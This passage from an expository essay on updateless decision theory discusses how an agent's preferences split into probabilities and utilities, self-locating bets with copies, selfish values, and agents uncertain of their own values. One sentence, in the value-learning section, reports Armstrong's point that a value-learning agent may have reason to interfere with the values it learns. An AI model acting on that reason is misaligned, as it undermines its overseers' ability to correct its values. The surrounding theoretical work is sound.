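But the agent prefers $(6,1)$, which scores 8, to $(2,3)$, which scores 7. So for two worlds, the theorem needs an extra condition that excludes such agents.

Wakker and Zank extend the result to infinitely many worlds without assuming a prior. They approximate each policy from above and below with policies that have finitely many different results. This requires a stronger continuity condition, without which an agent could rank a policy that yields something in every world below one that yields nothing in any world. They also assume that any set of worlds that matters can be split into two sets that both matter. This assumption suits a continuum of worlds better than Dai's list of programs, where a single program may matter on its own.

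### Only the products count

Each $V_j$ is a probability times a utility, and the agent's ranking gives us only the product. Take two worlds with weights of 1/2 each, and double all the utilities in the second. A policy that leads to $a$ in the first world and $b$ in the second is then worth

$$\tfrac12u(a)+\tfrac12\cdot2u(b)=\tfrac12u(a)+u(b).$$

Now undo the doubling and use weights of 1/3 and 2/3 instead. The policy is worth

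$$\tfrac13u(a)+\tfrac23u(b)=\tfrac23\Big[\tfrac12u(a)+u(b)\Big].$$

Every policy's value has changed by the same factor, so the ranking is the same. We can do this to the agent in Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging. If the agent's policy is to pay, it loses 100 dollars after tails and gets 10,000 after heads.

| Probability of heads | Utility of a dollar after heads | Utility of a dollar after tails | Value of paying |
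|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 4,950 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 | 9,801 |
| 99/100 | 1 | 99 | 9,801 |

Refusing is worth 0 in every row. The agent in the second row is almost sure of tails but cares 99 times as much about a dollar after heads as about a dollar after tails, and it ranks all policies exactly as the agent in the first row does. The probability of heads can be as small as we like, but not zero, because no finite utility can make up for a probability of zero. So these agents can be almost as sure of tails as an agent that has updated on seeing tails, and still pay.

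We can also add a constant to every utility in one world without changing how the agent ranks policies. If we add a million to the utility of every outcome after heads, the expected utilities of paying and refusing rise by the same amount. We therefore can't infer from the ranking whether the agent would rather the coin had landed heads.

Asking the agent for its probabilities may not help, since it will give whichever answer has the highest $U$. In Dai's urn example, a logarithmic score led the algorithm to state the correct odds. Suppose we offer the same score for predicting which of the two worlds is actual, to the agent with equal weights and doubled utilities in the second. If it states a probability $q$ for the first world, it maximises

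$$\tfrac12\log q+\log(1-q),$$

so it answers 1/3, as the agent with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 would.

### Savage's convention and Karni's alternative

Savage's theory answers this by assigning a unique probability to each event. If an agent would rather win a prize on heads than win the same prize on tails, heads is more probable according to the theory. This works only if the prize has the same utility in both cases. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, argues that this assumption is a convention that no choice could refute. Savage's axioms imply that some utility function that is the same in every state fits the agent's preferences, but other functions fit them equally well. For any positive, bounded function $\gamma$ on the states, we can divide the utilities in state $s$ by $\gamma(s)$, multiply the probability of $s$ by $\gamma(s)$, and rescale the probabilities to add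 up to 1.

Health insurance shows why the convention might be wrong. Suppose someone thinks they have an even chance of falling ill, and money would be worth half as much to them if they did. They will bet exactly like someone who thinks the chance is 1/3 and values money equally whether ill or well. The convention assigns them the second description, even though the first is true.

Karni instead tries to infer the split between probability and utility from choices. In his theory, the agent chooses a strategy that specifies an action and a bet for each observation it might make. For example, someone might decide in advance what diet to follow and what insurance to buy after each possible result of a cholesterol test. Actions can change the probabilities of what Karni calls effects, such as states of health, and the bets pay money depending on which effect occurs.

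Karni replaces Savage's constant prizes with "constant utility bets", whose payments exactly make up for the difference between being well and being ill. An agent holding one doesn't mind which effect occurs, so it judges actions only by their direct disutility, such as the effort of exercising. The strength of its preferences between actions should therefore stay the same whatever it has observed, and Karni uses this to identify such bets.

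An example with invented numbers shows why actions help. Suppose being well has utility 10 and being ill has utility 5, and exercise reduces the chance of illness from 1/2 to 1/5. Ignoring the effort, exercise raises expected utility from 7.5 to 9. We could also try to describe the same agent by giving both effects utility 10 and halving the weight on illness to compensate. But if the weights for each action have to add up to 1, exercising and not exercising are both worth 10, so this description wrongly implies that the agent has no reason to exercise. It would have predicted the agent's choices correctly if the agent could only bet on its health. Karni notes that an insurer who separates probability from utility incorrectly may offer a policy that the customer accepts but that gives the wrong incentives.

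### What is left for an agent that never updates

Karni's strategies are policies in the sense used here, so an updateless agent can also reveal how much it values the things its actions influence. The trouble comes with observations that its actions don't influence. In Karni's formula, the value of a strategy $I$ is

$$\sum_x \mu(x)\Big[\sum_\theta \pi(\theta\mid x,a)\,u(b(\theta),\theta)+v(a)\Big],$$

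where $a$ and $b$ are the action and bet that $I$ prescribes after observation $x$, $\theta$ is the effect, and $v(a)$ is the direct value of the action. The number $\mu(x)$ multiplies everything that follows $x$, and Karni interprets it as the probability of $x$. But we could halve $\mu(x)$ and double every utility after $x$, and no choice would change.

Karni rules this out by requiring the agent to be Bayesian, which he takes to mean that observations change its beliefs but not its tastes. The result of Omega's coin toss is an observation, so under this requirement we would treat the weights on heads and tails as beliefs. But an updateless agent doesn't change its beliefs or its tastes when it sees the coin. We can still stipulate that its tastes are the same after heads and after tails, but that is Savage's convention again.

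Wakker and Zank list other ways of identifying probabilities, all of which use information beyond observable choices. One compares an option given one event with an option given another, but an updateless agent never evaluates an option given heads alone. In another, an experimenter stipulates hypothetical probabilities for the states. An updateless agent could tell us what it would choose if heads had a probability of 0.9, but its answer would describe an agent with a different prior. We could learn about the actual agent from this only by assuming that both agents have the same utilities.

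Watching an agent update on evidence wouldn't be enough either. If an observation has likelihood $\lambda_j$ in world $j$, Wakker and Zank represent the updated preferences by

$$\sum_j\lambda_jV_j(x_j).$$

Updating multiplies the product of probability and utility by the likelihood of the evidence, so the new ranking is the same however the original one was split into probability and utility. The paper concludes that Bayesian updating depends more on the sure-thing principle than on having a prior.

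The split between probability and utility is therefore uncertain for updating agents too. But when an agent updates, we have some reason to call one factor its probability, because we take that factor to respond to evidence. For an updateless agent, the reason has to come from outside its ranking of policies. It might come from the symmetry of the coin, or from a part of the agent's program that stores a prior separately.

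### The third box

In October 2009, two months after proposing updateless decision theory, Dai asked why human preferences divide into beliefs and values at all. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (Dai, 2009) separates this into two puzzles. The first is why our preferences are roughly additive across worlds, and the second is why we represent these additive preferences with one probability function and one utility function.

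Dai illustrated the first puzzle in the comments. He offers you a choice of three boxes. Two are free and transparent, one containing an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque and costs a penny, and he has tossed a coin to decide which fruit to put in it. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser has no reason to pay the penny. An updateless agent might pay because it prefers getting an apple in one world and an orange in the other to getting the same fruit in both. Dai says such an agent can't be said to have a belief about which of the two worlds is real.

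The preference for variety violates the sure-thing principle. The agent wants an orange in the first world if the second contains an apple, and an apple if the second contains an orange. Representing these preferences as a sum over worlds would require both $V_1(\text{orange})>V_1(\text{apple})$ and $V_1(\text{apple})>V_1(\text{orange})$, so no choice of weights and utilities represents this agent.

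Dai later corrected the example. Someone who prefers apples after heads and oranges after tails would pay for a box that matches, and their preferences are additive. The sure-thing principle only rules out preferring both kinds of opaque box (apple after heads and orange after heads) to both transparent ones. One reader suggested that owning a Nintendo and owning a game for it also depend on each other, but Dai replied that both are in the same world, so a single utility function can account for the combination. To exclude effects such as a more varied diet, he stipulated that the universe ends as soon as you have eaten the fruit.

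On the second puzzle, Dai cites Nesov's observation that two probability functions can replace a probability function and a utility function. Suppose events $A$ and $B$ each have probability 1/2, and their utilities are 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each probability by its utility gives 3/4 and 1/4. These products add up to 1, so we can treat them as a second probability function $Q$. The utility of an event is $Q$ divided by $P$, its probability. If we replace $P$ with the average of $P$ and $Q$, the probabilities become 5/8 and 3/8 and the utilities become 6/5 and 2/3. $A$ is still better than $B$, but its probability has gone up.

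Nesov thought the choice of representation wasn't very interesting because it doesn't affect behaviour. Dai's counterexample was Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what humanity would want if our beliefs were correct. The AI would replace our false beliefs but be much more reluctant to change our values, so it would need to tell the two apart.

Suppose the two worlds in the rescaling example are equally likely. The agent with weights of 1/2 and doubled utilities in the second world then has correct beliefs, while the one with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 has false beliefs. Both refuse a policy that gains 3 units of undoubled utility in the first world and loses 2 in the second. Correcting the second agent's weights to 1/2 makes it accept the policy, while the first agent still refuses.

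Dai suggested two reasons why people might nevertheless have ended up with a particular split. First, having one probability function instead of two halves the amount of updating. Second, if people have similar priors and put most of their differences into their utilities, they can share information more easily, because they can report a conclusion without passing on all the evidence for it.

### A prior as a measure of caring

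In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (December 2009), Dai listed four accounts of what a prior over worlds might mean. Perhaps only one world is real, and the prior gives our beliefs about which one it is. Perhaps all the worlds are real, and the prior gives our beliefs about which one we are in. Perhaps some worlds are more real than others, and the prior measures how real each one is. Or perhaps all the worlds are real, and the prior measures how much we care about each.

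Dai's main worry about all four accounts was arbitrariness. A prior is supposed to represent what we believe before seeing anything, but any particular prior already contains information. For example, we could weight worlds by how likely a universal computer running a random program is to produce them, but then we have to choose a computer. Dai leaned towards the fourth account because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. This account also fits updateless choice well, since the agent that pays Omega has no reason to care less about what happens after heads just because it saw tails. It makes the preference for variety across worlds look less strange too, since someone who cares about two real places might want them to be different.

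A commenter objected that if priors are a matter of taste, we might as well care only about the worlds where everything goes well for us. Dai replied that we do care about other worlds, and that we don't choose to ignore them for the same reason we don't change our utility functions to make every outcome infinitely good. He asked whether the commenter, if convinced that all worlds were real, would spend all their money on lottery tickets. If not, they may already care more about simple worlds.

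The commenter's better argument was that wishful thinking had failed when they tried it when younger, whereas a prior that favours simple worlds had worked. This seems to show that evidence can test a prior in a way that it can't test values. Dai suggested that this might just be how it feels to care about worlds in proportion to their simplicity. The argument also has a problem, because we need a prior to give less weight to the many worlds that fit everything the commenter remembers but where wishes start coming true tomorrow.

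The contrast between probability and utility is weaker still for an updateless agent, because evidence changes its actions but not its prior or its values.

Another reader asked whether a creationist and an atheist would then differ only in taste. Dai denied this, because an agent's preferences still determine which decisions are right for it. But on Dai's account, two people who weight the worlds differently can both reason perfectly and never agree, and neither has grounds for calling the other's prior mistaken. Many people will see that as a reason to reject the account. The alternatives also have difficulties. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, a later post that draws on Dai's work, points out that a 10% chance of rain tomorrow doesn't refer to any tangible fact about the world, and argues that the usual definitions of probability don't really work.

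Mathematical uncertainty is harder to interpret as a measure of how much an agent cares about different worlds. The earlier agent is 90% confident that Omega's code returns "give $100". If it does, there is no world in which the same code returns something else, so the other 10% can't measure how much the agent cares about such a world. More computation could also show that the agent's confidence was misplaced, but not that the agent cared about the wrong worlds.

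Dai's formula separates probability from utility, because $U$ covers the worlds and the probabilities from mathematical intuition multiply $U$ from outside. In the discussion of the third box, he said that such an agent has beliefs about mathematical facts but not about empirical ones. Those beliefs don't help us split $U$. We could calibrate $U$ by offering bets on a digit of pi that nobody has computed, but we would learn only the value of each whole vector, and the term for each world would still be a product of probability and utility.

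### What a reported utility is worth

A utility of 12 that an updateless agent assigns to an outcome has no meaning on its own. Even comparing utilities in different worlds is meaningless without the prior that goes with them. The table shows which claims about an additive agent are true for every split into probability and utility that fits its ranking of policies.

| Claim | Same on every split? |
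|---|---|
| It prefers one policy to another | Yes |
| In a given world, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff | Yes |
| It would give up 100 dollars after tails to get 10,000 after heads | Yes |
| Nothing that happens in a certain world affects its choices | Yes, but the world may be impossible or just of no interest to it |
| It thinks heads is more likely than tails | No |
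| A dollar is worth more to it after heads than after tails | No |
| It would rather the coin had landed heads | No |

If an agent wants variety between worlds, its preferences can't be split into probabilities and utilities, so we can report only $U$ or a ranking of vectors. For an additive agent, we can report the products $V_j$, or give the utilities along with the prior and the convention behind them. The earlier calibration of counterfactual mugging took the probabilities from the fairness of the coin and assumed that a given balance has the same utility after heads as after tails. Without those assumptions, we can no longer say that the agent pays whenever $u(100)$ is below 1/2, but it still pays whenever the products show a larger gain in the world with the prize than loss in the other.

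## Specifying utility for agents with copies, self-interest or uncertain values

An additive agent gives each world a weight, which we can read as a probability, a degree of concern or a mixture of the two. A world might also contain several copies of the agent, each uncertain which copy it is. If the agent handles this indexical uncertainty by weighting each possible identity as if it were a separate world, it can end up without a utility function.

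### Three buttons

Dai argues in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) that independence fails for this kind of uncertainty. In his example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives you vaccine A if you are the original and vaccine B if you are the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works.

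You and the copy reason the same way, so you both press the same button. Dai doesn't give any odds, but suppose exactly one vaccine works and each is equally likely to be the one. If you both press A, you both get vaccine A, and you succeed with probability 1/2. Pressing B gives the same probability. If you both press C, one of you gets each vaccine, and you are certain to succeed.

If the outcomes are "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B", pressing C looks like an even mixture of the two, because you are equally likely to be the original or the copy. You are indifferent between the vaccines, so by independence you should also be indifferent between C and the other buttons. But you strictly prefer C, so no utility function on these outcomes fits your preferences.

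The problem is that how much you want vaccine A depends on what the other person gets. If they get A, you would rather have B, and vice versa. But if we describe whole worlds, and assign utility 1 to a world where somebody gets a working vaccine and 0 to any other, the difficulty disappears:

| Button | Vaccine A works | Vaccine B works | Expected utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
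| B | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This is ordinary expected utility, so it satisfies the independence axiom. The only probabilities in it are about which vaccine works. As Dai noticed, the probability of being the original is no longer used.

So the utility function of an agent with copies must take a complete world history as its argument, including what happens to every copy. It can combine the copies' outcomes in any way. Here it values one working vaccine as highly as two. The independence axiom allows this because it only restricts how an agent combines different worlds.

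Nesov extended the problem to every kind of uncertainty because, he argued, possible worlds can trade with each other. In his example, a fair coin determines which of two agents will exist. Each can produce some of what it values or a larger amount of what the other values. If these amounts are 1 and 3 units, each set of values gets 0.5 units on average when each agent works for itself, and 1.5 when each works for the other. Nesov called independence an approximation that breaks down as agents get better at studying counterfactuals.

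Dai's post separates two ways locations can interact. An action in one location can change what happens in the other, or what the agent wants in one can depend on what it has in the other. Nesov's trade is an interaction of consequences, since each agent helps only because the other would do the same. Counterfactual mugging has this structure too, and an agent that pays Omega can still satisfy independence. Independence fails when the agent's preferences interact across worlds, as with the agent that wants an apple in one world and an orange in the other. That agent's $U$ has to take a vector of histories as its argument, because even the history of a whole world is not enough.

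### Adding copies up or averaging them

A utility function on whole worlds still has to specify how much each copy counts. Armstrong (2011) shows in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that this weighting determines which bets to accept in some problems that philosophers usually treat as questions about probability. In one of his cases, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person after heads or two identical people after tails, in identical rooms. Each person can pay $x$ pounds for a coupon that is worth 1 pound if the coin landed tails. Everyone in the experiment makes the same choice.

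If the agent adds up the gains of all the copies, buying the coupon is worth

$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12\cdot2(1-x)=1-\tfrac32x,$$

so it will pay up to 2/3 of a pound. If it averages their gains, buying is worth

$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12(1-x)=\tfrac12-x,$$

and it will pay only up to 1/2.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person in such an experiment should give heads a probability of 1/3, as "thirders" say, or 1/2, as "halfers" say. The adding agent bets like a thirder and the averaging agent bets like a halfer, although both used a probability of 1/2 for the coin and neither estimated its chance of being a particular copy. As before, doubling the utilities in one world has the same effect as doubling its odds. Here the adding agent's utilities double because two people are paid.

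Averaging has an awkward consequence. Suppose the agent also cares about $\Omega$ other people, who exist whichever way the coin lands and whom the bet doesn't affect. The highest price it will pay is then

$$\frac{2+2\Omega}{4+3\Omega}.$$

This is 1/2 if there are no other people, about 0.65 with ten other people, and close to 2/3 in a large population. So the agent's bets on the same coin depend on how many bystanders there are. Armstrong compares this to a familiar problem for halfers, whose probabilities depend on which observers they count themselves among.

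Dai returned to these questions in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). He noted that UDT turns approaches to anthropic reasoning (reasoning from the fact that one exists) into different preferences, which seems to sidestep the problem. He asked whether this is right and, if so, where the preferences are supposed to come from. Few people have a settled view on whether a benefit to two copies of themselves is twice as good as the same benefit to one, so they can't answer the calibration questions or decide how to bet.

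### Whose welfare is mine?

A selfish person cares about their own welfare rather than total or average welfare. But before they know who they are, "my welfare" doesn't refer to anyone in particular. After tails, two people have an equal claim to be "me". *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes UDT as treating you as all your copies at once until you learn which one you are. Armstrong compares selfish copies to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They express the same belief but want different things if they live in different countries.

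Another of Dai's posts, *Where do selfish values come from?*, considers three ways to design a selfish agent.

- It could have a utility function over its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent.
- It could have a fixed utility function over worlds that includes a detailed description of the agent itself.
- It could start by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

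Dai says that an agent concerned with its perceptions would refuse to pay Omega, and so would one whose concern narrows as it learns. Both would therefore want to change how they make decisions. In the comments, he gives a simpler example of an egoist who knows that a machine will copy them and then let one copy choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist would like that copy to choose the 2 units. But if the copy is also an egoist, it will take the 1 unit.

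A fixed self-description avoids this conflict, but Dai doesn't think it explains human selfishness, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. A commenter suggested that a pointer would be enough, like a number in a computer's memory that refers to a place in a file on that computer. On another computer, the same number would refer to something else. This could explain how a person's brain picks out that person. But after copying, each copy's pointer refers to that copy, so an agent choosing from the prior would still have to decide which copy counts.

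An agent whose concern narrows might freeze its values and keep caring about the person it has become. Dai points out that a human could also decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and rewind those values to an earlier point. Rewinding to before their first observation would make them care about everyone. Dai also considers that we might keep an inconsistent decision theory because we value having one that isn't too alien. He doesn't choose between these options.

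### Can a utility function over worlds be selfish?

In the 2023 post, Dai says that UDT avoids the problem by implicitly assuming, through the "type signature" of its utility function, that the agent has no indexical values. The type signature specifies what kind of input the function accepts, which in UDT is a world. A selfish value also needs a person in that world as input.

We can test this by letting both copies choose after they learn whether they are in the left or right room. Each can keep 1 unit of pleasure or give the other copy 2 units.

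| Left copy | Right copy | Left gets | Right gets |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Keeps | Keeps | 1 | 1 |
| Gives | Gives | 2 | 2 |
| Keeps | Gives | 3 | 0 |
| Gives | Keeps | 0 | 3 |

Two selfish copies that update would both keep their unit. No utility function that increases with each copy's welfare can make this the best policy, because both copies do better if both give. If the function counts only the left copy's welfare, the best policy is for the left copy to keep and the right copy to give, but then the right copy isn't acting in its own interest. So a function over worlds can favour a particular person but not whoever is choosing. Dai's claim holds unless we allow functions that assign higher utility to both copies having less.

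That might not be a fault in UDT. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, argued in a comment on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so failing to do so is irrational. She compared selfish copies to someone whose plans for the future keep changing. In both cases, versions of one agent disagree, and she thinks rational agents should be able to settle the disagreement by internal negotiation.

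This argument is persuasive for someone who expects to be copied. But if a coin toss determines who will exist, nobody in the experiment existed early enough to make the commitment. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, by the LessWrong user Beluga, makes this point and offers another way to work out what selfish people should pay for the coupon.

Beluga imagines that each of the two rooms contains a gnome before the toss, and that a gnome adopts the goals of any human who appears in its room. After heads, a human appears in one of the rooms, with equal probability for each. After tails, a human appears in each room. So when a gnome sees a human, it updates its probability of tails to 2/3 and advises a selfish human to pay up to 2/3 of the coupon's value.

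An earlier version of Armstrong's paper had argued for 1/2, on the grounds that selfish agents face the same problem as agents that average. The 2017 version gives both answers, one for each of two kinds of selfishness. It calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If they buy the coupon for $x$, the utilities from Beauty's point of view are:

| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
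|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | $-x$ | $-x$ |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | $-x$ |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | $1-x$ | $1-x$ |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If Beauty is physically selfish, she cares only about her own body. If she is psychologically selfish, she also cares about Snow White in the world where Snow White exists instead of her, because the two are psychologically identical. Both kinds of selfishness can be written as functions of whole worlds, so an updateless agent could have either as its utility function. They agree in ordinary life, so it is hard to say that either is what we meant by "selfish". Armstrong doesn't think selfishness is a stable concept, since agents that can change their definition of it will be motivated to do so.

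Mixing the two columns can lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose someone averages over the people they might be, but stops caring about any world where they turn out not to exist. Before learning their name, they will pay at most 1/2 for the coupon, so they refuse it at 0.55. Yet they know they will pay up to 2/3 once they learn their name, whichever it is, and no single utility function over worlds gives both prices.

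The worlds where an agent doesn't exist can matter to altruists too. Someone who adds up everybody's gains will pay up to 2/3, as before. A commenter under Beluga's post considered a person who adds up everyone's gains only in worlds where that person exists. Buying the coupon is then worth

$$\tfrac14(-x)+\tfrac12\cdot2(1-x)=1-\tfrac54x,$$

so they will pay up to 4/5. This assumes a utility of 0 for every world without them. The choice of 0 makes no difference here, but it would if their policy affected whether they existed.

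### When the agent doesn't know its values

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has raised a related objection to choosing from an earlier standpoint. In a version of the theory called UDT2, an agent goes back to what it knew at some earlier time, briefly searches for the best policy given that knowledge, and then does what the policy prescribes for its present situation. At the earlier standpoint, the agent has less information and less time to think, but it uses its present utility function. Ngo finds this suspicious, because if the agent goes back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is, it's unclear how it could know what it cares about.

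The traditional answer is that an updateless agent has the same utility function from the beginning, so it doesn't need to borrow one. That works for a program with a fixed $U$ in its code, but not for people, who acquire many of their values through experience, or for agents designed to learn values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes a value-learning agent as selecting the values it will come to have. If it judges that process by its current values, it may have a reason to interfere with what it learns.

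Using the present utility function to judge a choice from an earlier viewpoint can change what the agent does. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, suppose the agent cares only about gardens after tails but would have cared only about music after heads, and that it spends all its money on whatever it cares about. If the agent sees tails and judges its choice from before the toss, but still values only gardens, then paying means losing 100 dollars' worth of gardens on tails and gaining none on heads, where it would spend the money on music. It therefore refuses, even though it has considered both worlds.

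Ngo considers letting the policy depend on the utility function the agent turns out to have. From the earlier standpoint, the agent would then choose the policy that best serves all the utility functions it might end up with. If each possible self affects only its own results, we can simply choose the best action for each self separately. But in the mugging, a policy of paying benefits one self at another's expense. If a dollar spent on music counts for $c$ times as much as a dollar spent on gardens, the agent should pay when $c$ is above 1/100. Neither self's preferences determine $c$, because a utility function has no natural scale.

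### Putting possible selves on one scale

Ngo notes that there is no canonical way to combine the utilities of different agents. We could give equal weight to a dollar spent on each self's cause, but this favours values that are cheap to satisfy. The usual alternatives are to give each self's utilities the same range or the same spread, or to have the selves bargain. An example with invented numbers shows how these methods can give different results. The agent has to commit to a project before it learns which self it will be, and each self is equally likely.

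| Project | Utility to garden-lover | Utility to music-lover | Sum, equal ranges | Sum, equal spreads | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Park | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.38 | 0 |
| Concert hall | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Music school with a small garden | 1 | 4 | 1.10 | 2.24 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can equalise the ranges by setting each self's worst project to 0 and its best to 1. The school then wins because it is the music-lover's joint favourite and also gives the garden-lover some utility. If we instead equalise the spreads by dividing each self's utilities by their standard deviation across the four projects, the park wins.

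Adding or removing a project that nobody would choose can change the result of either method. If we remove "Nothing" from the list and equalise the spreads again, the school beats the park by 2.34 to 2.22. If we instead add a motorway worth 0 to the garden-lover and −4 to the music-lover to the original list, the music-lover's range doubles. The park then beats the school by 1.5 to 1.1 when we equalise the ranges.

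A common bargaining rule, which Garrabrant's couple use, picks the option with the highest product of the two selves' gains over some fallback, here "Nothing". The selves therefore don't need a shared scale, but they must agree on the fallback. Of the four projects, this rule picks the school. If the agent can randomise, the rule picks the park with probability 4/9 and the school otherwise, which violates the independence axiom.

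After considering a rule for learning values, Ngo concluded that the agent has to go back to an earlier set of preferences as well as an earlier state of knowledge. Those preferences could include views about how its values should develop. The agent would then choose its policy and its way of learning values together. This gives it a single utility function again if its earlier preferences determine how to compare gardens with music. If they don't, we still have to choose a scale. Ngo remarks that the proposal makes UDT more like an ethical theory.

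Nesov's trading worlds raise the same question. In the comments on *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai asked for a rule that would produce a compromise from a set of agents' probabilities, preferences and resources. Nesov had suggested that the weights might come from how much control each agent has over the world. Armstrong also says that his theory is incomplete for non-identical agents until it includes a fair, or at least agreed, method for dividing gains.

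We can't infer the right scale from the agent's behavior either, because its choices depend only on the products of probability and utility. So choosing a scale is in effect choosing part of the prior.

### How far back should the agent go?

An agent that judges from an earlier point can make more of these trades. In the garden and music example, it refuses to pay if it judges from after the toss, but it pays if it judges from before it had either set of values and counts a dollar spent on each equally.

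Going back has drawbacks besides the lack of information and thinking time. The agent may even fail to act on what it learns about its own values. Suppose it starts out thinking that gardens and music are equally likely to be the one thing that matters, and will later get conclusive evidence. A world full of gardens is worth 10 if gardens matter, and a world full of music is worth 9 if music matters. If each set of values counts only what happens in the world where it turns out to be correct, following the evidence is worth 9.5 on average, and making gardens regardless is worth 5.

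But suppose each set of values gives equal weight to both possible worlds. Following the evidence is still worth 9.5, since each set of values is satisfied in one world. Making gardens in both worlds scores 20 by the garden values and 0 by the music values, for an average of 10. The updateless agent therefore makes gardens even after learning that music is what matters. It would have made music if it had chosen its policy after getting the evidence.

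A compromise is to go back only to the latest point at which the agent knew who it was and what it valued but didn't yet know the result of the relevant event. In Nesov's story, that could be just before the toss. The people created by a coin toss can't use this compromise, since they have no earlier point to return to. It can also be hard to sustain when agents compete. An agent that commits first can force the others to adapt to its policy, so each has an incentive to decide earlier, when it knows less.

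Agents that change how they make decisions until they no longer want to may not converge on the right standpoint, because wanting to keep a standpoint doesn't make it the right one. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch conditions under which several kinds of updateless expected utility maximiser would keep their properties over time. An agent that becomes updateless only after seeing tails can take that moment as its starting point, refuse Omega's request, and pay in any later game whose coin hasn't yet landed. An agent that starts from before the toss pays in both games. Neither need have any reason by its own standards to adopt the other's starting point.

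## Choosing what the word "utility" should name

An updateless agent can keep judging policies from its starting point without ranking them by expected utility. Garrabrant's couple, for example, rank policies by the product of two expected utilities. Whether they have a "utility function" depends partly on what the term means, which Garrabrant, Dai and Nesov discussed in the comments on McCluskey's blog post *Review of AI Alignment Progress* (February 2023).

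### The exchange

McCluskey wrote that he felt less confused when he gave up utility functions and thought of values as embedded in heuristics or subagents. Dai objected that utility functions are the only kind of values we know to be reflectively stable. An agent with a utility function would want to keep it and to build other agents with the same one, but we don't know what agents with other kinds of values will want in the long run.

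Garrabrant replied that reflective stability had made him reject utility. He saw a conflict between stability and updating, so he gave up updating, and with it the independence axiom and utility. He admitted that this makes things "very messy and confusing", especially when the uncertainty is about logic. He also said that he wanted to replace utility functions with something more general but compatible with them.

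Dai answered that UDT still has utility functions, even though it doesn't satisfy independence. He asked whether the disagreement was only about terminology. He also asked whether Garrabrant wanted a different name for the representation of value in whatever decision theory turns out to be correct, and if so, why.

Nesov asked where UDT gets its utility functions from, and why it doesn't allow arbitrary preferences over policies. In his account, utility functions come from agents that update. Such an agent acts in many hypothetical situations, and its actions are coherent with each other only if its preferences take the form of expected utility. It can then become stable by switching to UDT, but after that it makes a single decision, and the reason its preferences took that form no longer applies.

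This account fits an agent that used to update. In Dai's original proposal, a designer gives the program its utility function, so the program has no such history. Even when the account fits, it explains why an agent has an expected-utility function but doesn't show whether the agent should keep it. A couple who became updateless while ranking policies by a product would keep the product for the same reason.

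Garrabrant agreed with Dai that UDT, as Dai had specified it, has utility functions, and asked what Dai meant by saying it lacks independence. The agent Garrabrant had in mind might strictly prefer a mixture of two outcomes to either one, and he didn't think anyone should describe it as having a "utility". If Dai was using the word for something more general than expected-utility maximisation, they mostly disagreed about terminology. Garrabrant would keep the unqualified word for expected utility, partly because people already use it that way and partly because he thinks the theory is nice enough to deserve it. If he had to give up "utility", he would still keep "utility function" for expected utility.

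### What Dai's function can represent

Dai's 2009 proposal suggests an answer to Garrabrant's question about independence. Its function $U$ takes a vector containing one history for each world, and it doesn't have to be a sum over worlds. Garrabrant's couple fit this form exactly. Let $E_1$ be where they live if Bob gets the job in California and $E_2$ where they live if he doesn't, and let $a$ and $b$ be Alice's and Bob's utilities. Then we can write

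$$U(E_1,E_2)=\big[0.8\,a(E_1)+0.2\,a(E_2)\big]\,\big[0.8\,b(E_1)+0.2\,b(E_2)\big].$$

This is the product the couple already use to rank their policies. They have a utility function in Dai's sense but not in Garrabrant's, although their preferences are the same either way.

Dai's algorithm takes an expectation of $U$ only over mathematical uncertainty. Suppose California is impossible, and the couple are considering a one-in-eight chance of Atlanta, with Boston otherwise. If three coin tosses decide, $U$ is 0.3025, slightly better than the 0.300 for going straight to Boston.

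Now let three binary digits of pi that nobody has computed decide instead, with Atlanta if they are all 1s. The couple will go to Atlanta in every world or to Boston in every world, and they don't know which. The algorithm averages the two values of $U$:

$$\tfrac18(0.18)+\tfrac78(0.30)=0.285.$$

This is worse than going straight to Boston, so the couple would like to leave the decision to the coins but not to the digits, even though the odds are the same. They satisfy independence for mathematical uncertainty but violate it for coin tosses. It could therefore be correct for Garrabrant to say that Dai's UDT has utility functions and for Dai to say that it doesn't have independence.

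### The same problem in economics

Economists have long used "utility" in several senses. *Utility* (Broome, 1991) begins with the plain English meaning, usefulness. Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, and William Stanley Jevons brought Bentham's definition into economics in the 1870s. Later economists used the word for the good an object produces, rather than its tendency to produce it.

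Economists then added a technical definition of utility. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, describes utility in this sense as the value of any function that represents a person's preferences, so that one thing has more utility than another exactly when the person prefers it. Expected utility theory narrows this to functions whose expectation represents the person's preferences between gambles. Neither definition implies that utility measures how well off anyone is. But economists also kept using the word for wellbeing, and many came to assume that an expected-utility function measures wellbeing.

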